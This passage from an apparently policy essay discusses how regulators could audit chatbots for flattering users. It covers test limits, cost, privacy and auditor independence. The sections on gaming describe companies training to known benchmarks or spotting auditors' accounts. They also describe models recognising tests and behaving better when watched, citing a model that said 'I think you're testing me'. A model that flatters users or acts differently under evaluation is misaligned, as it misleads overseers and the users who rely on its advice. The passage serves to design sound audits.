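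The regulator must also decide whether uncertainty in the estimate should count for or against the company. If the limit were 10 points, the chatbot in the example would clearly fail, because the whole interval lies above 10. If the limit were 15, the estimate would exceed it, but the true gap might not. A regulator could fail only companies whose whole interval is above the limit, or pass only those whose whole interval is below it. The first rule would give companies a reason to run small, imprecise tests, so the order should set a minimum number of pairs. Reducing the margin of error in the example from five points to two would take about 2,600 pairs.

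A chatbot could meet a limit on the gap alone by praising everyone's plans, including strangers'. The audit should therefore include plans with known flaws, such as the café's missing rent, and count how often the chatbot mentions those flaws. It should also check for warmth, so that a company can't pass by making its chatbot cold.

On dangerous subjects, an average can obscure rare but harmful replies. If a chatbot gave no dangerous reply in 300 test conversations about medication, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 1,000 out of 100,000 such conversations a year would include a dangerous reply.

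### Gaming and test recognition

A company that knows the test questions can train its chatbot to answer them well without changing how it answers ordinary users. Kran and colleagues recommend training models against DarkBench to reduce dark patterns. That may improve the models, but a high DarkBench score would then no longer be independent evidence of improvement.

Auditors can publish the method and a few example questions, keep the rest secret, and write new ones each year. They can then compare results on the published and new questions. If the gap were two points on the published ones and 15 on the new ones, the chatbot would probably have learned the test.

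A company could also recognise the auditor's accounts and give them a more candid version of the chatbot. Volkswagen similarly installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Auditors can make this harder by opening accounts under ordinary names and checking the company's records to see whether other users received the same version.

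A model may detect a test even if its developer does not want it to. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had replied "I think you're testing me" during a check for political sycophancy. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit will make the product look more candid than it is.

Matched pairs are harder for a chatbot to recognise as a test, because each prompt looks like an ordinary request on its own. The auditor must send the two versions from separate accounts, or the chatbot's memory could link them. The auditor can also mix test prompts with real ones, with users' permission, and ask another model to pick out the tests. If that model does much better than chance, the prompts need rewriting. The chatbot might still recognise the test, so the auditor should also check a sample of real conversations for flattery.

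### Privacy, cost and independence

Auditors who read real conversations would see very private details, including users' illnesses and family disputes. In the 6(b) inquiry, the FTC asked for complaints without identifying information and excluded messages that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act protects from disclosure. An audit could go further by having the company count topics on its own systems and share only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust those totals. A reasonable compromise would be for the auditor to check a few hundred conversations on the company's premises, with the users' consent. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so this sample would be better for checking the company's method than for estimating how common flattery is.

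The basic test is cheap. If two people each graded all 800 replies in the worked example, at three minutes a reply, they would need 80 hours in total, which would cost $4,000 at $50 an hour. The human comparison would cost $22,500 for 200 scenarios, with three advisers per scenario each working 15 minutes at $150 an hour. Long conversations and repeated tests would add to the cost, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford it.

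A start-up might not be able to afford a full audit after every update. Illinois exempts smaller companies by revenue, but a small companion app could flatter its users more than a large general chatbot does. Basing the duty on the number of users and the subjects they discuss would make more sense. A small business that used a developer's audited chatbot unchanged could rely on the developer's results. If the business instructed the chatbot to encourage every customer, it would have to run at least the basic test itself.

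Auditors have difficulty being independent because the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. An accounting firm that assessed Facebook under a 2012 FTC order reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. Under a new settlement in 2019, the FTC had to approve the assessor, and the assessor could not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

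In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the Senate's text lets the developer insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. These limits may be reasonable for material about weapons, but in an audit of flattery they could stop the auditor from keeping the chatbot's replies, which another expert would need to check the grades.

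A regulator could instead choose the auditor from an approved list and charge the company for the audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. The former officials at Georgetown Law would prefer government agencies to conduct the audits themselves, or at least be able to review them. Few agencies have the staff to conduct audits, but reviewing a sample of another auditor's grades would take much less expertise.

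### Which demands are realistic

The grades below assume that the regulator has the legal power to make each demand.

| Demand | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over training objectives, A/B tests, launch reviews and complaints | Practicable now | The FTC has already asked chatbot companies for similar records |
| Run a paired test of first replies on the live product | Practicable now | The method is simple and cheap |
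| Repeat a short paired test before each update | Practicable now | Companies already run other tests before launch |
| Compare medication advice with pharmacists' advice | Practicable now | The profession has standards to apply |
| Compare advice about quarrels with human advice | Practicable with research | Sensible advisers may disagree |
| Measure the effects of long memory and long conversations | Practicable with research | Simulated users may not behave like real ones |
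| Set a pass mark based on harm | Practicable with research | Nobody has linked the size of the gap to users' losses |
| Prove that a model did not recognise the test | Unrealistic | An auditor can reduce the risk but not rule it out |
| Identify and notify everyone who received flattering advice | Unrealistic | Graders disagree too often about single replies |
| Certify that a chatbot never flatters | Unrealistic | No finite test could establish it |

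FTC orders often last 20 years, so a settlement could begin with the tests that are practical now and add others as researchers develop them. The order would have to specify who decides when a new test is ready and how the company can object. If it only required the company to use the best available test, the FTC and the company could call opposing experts, as in the court's example in *LabMD*.
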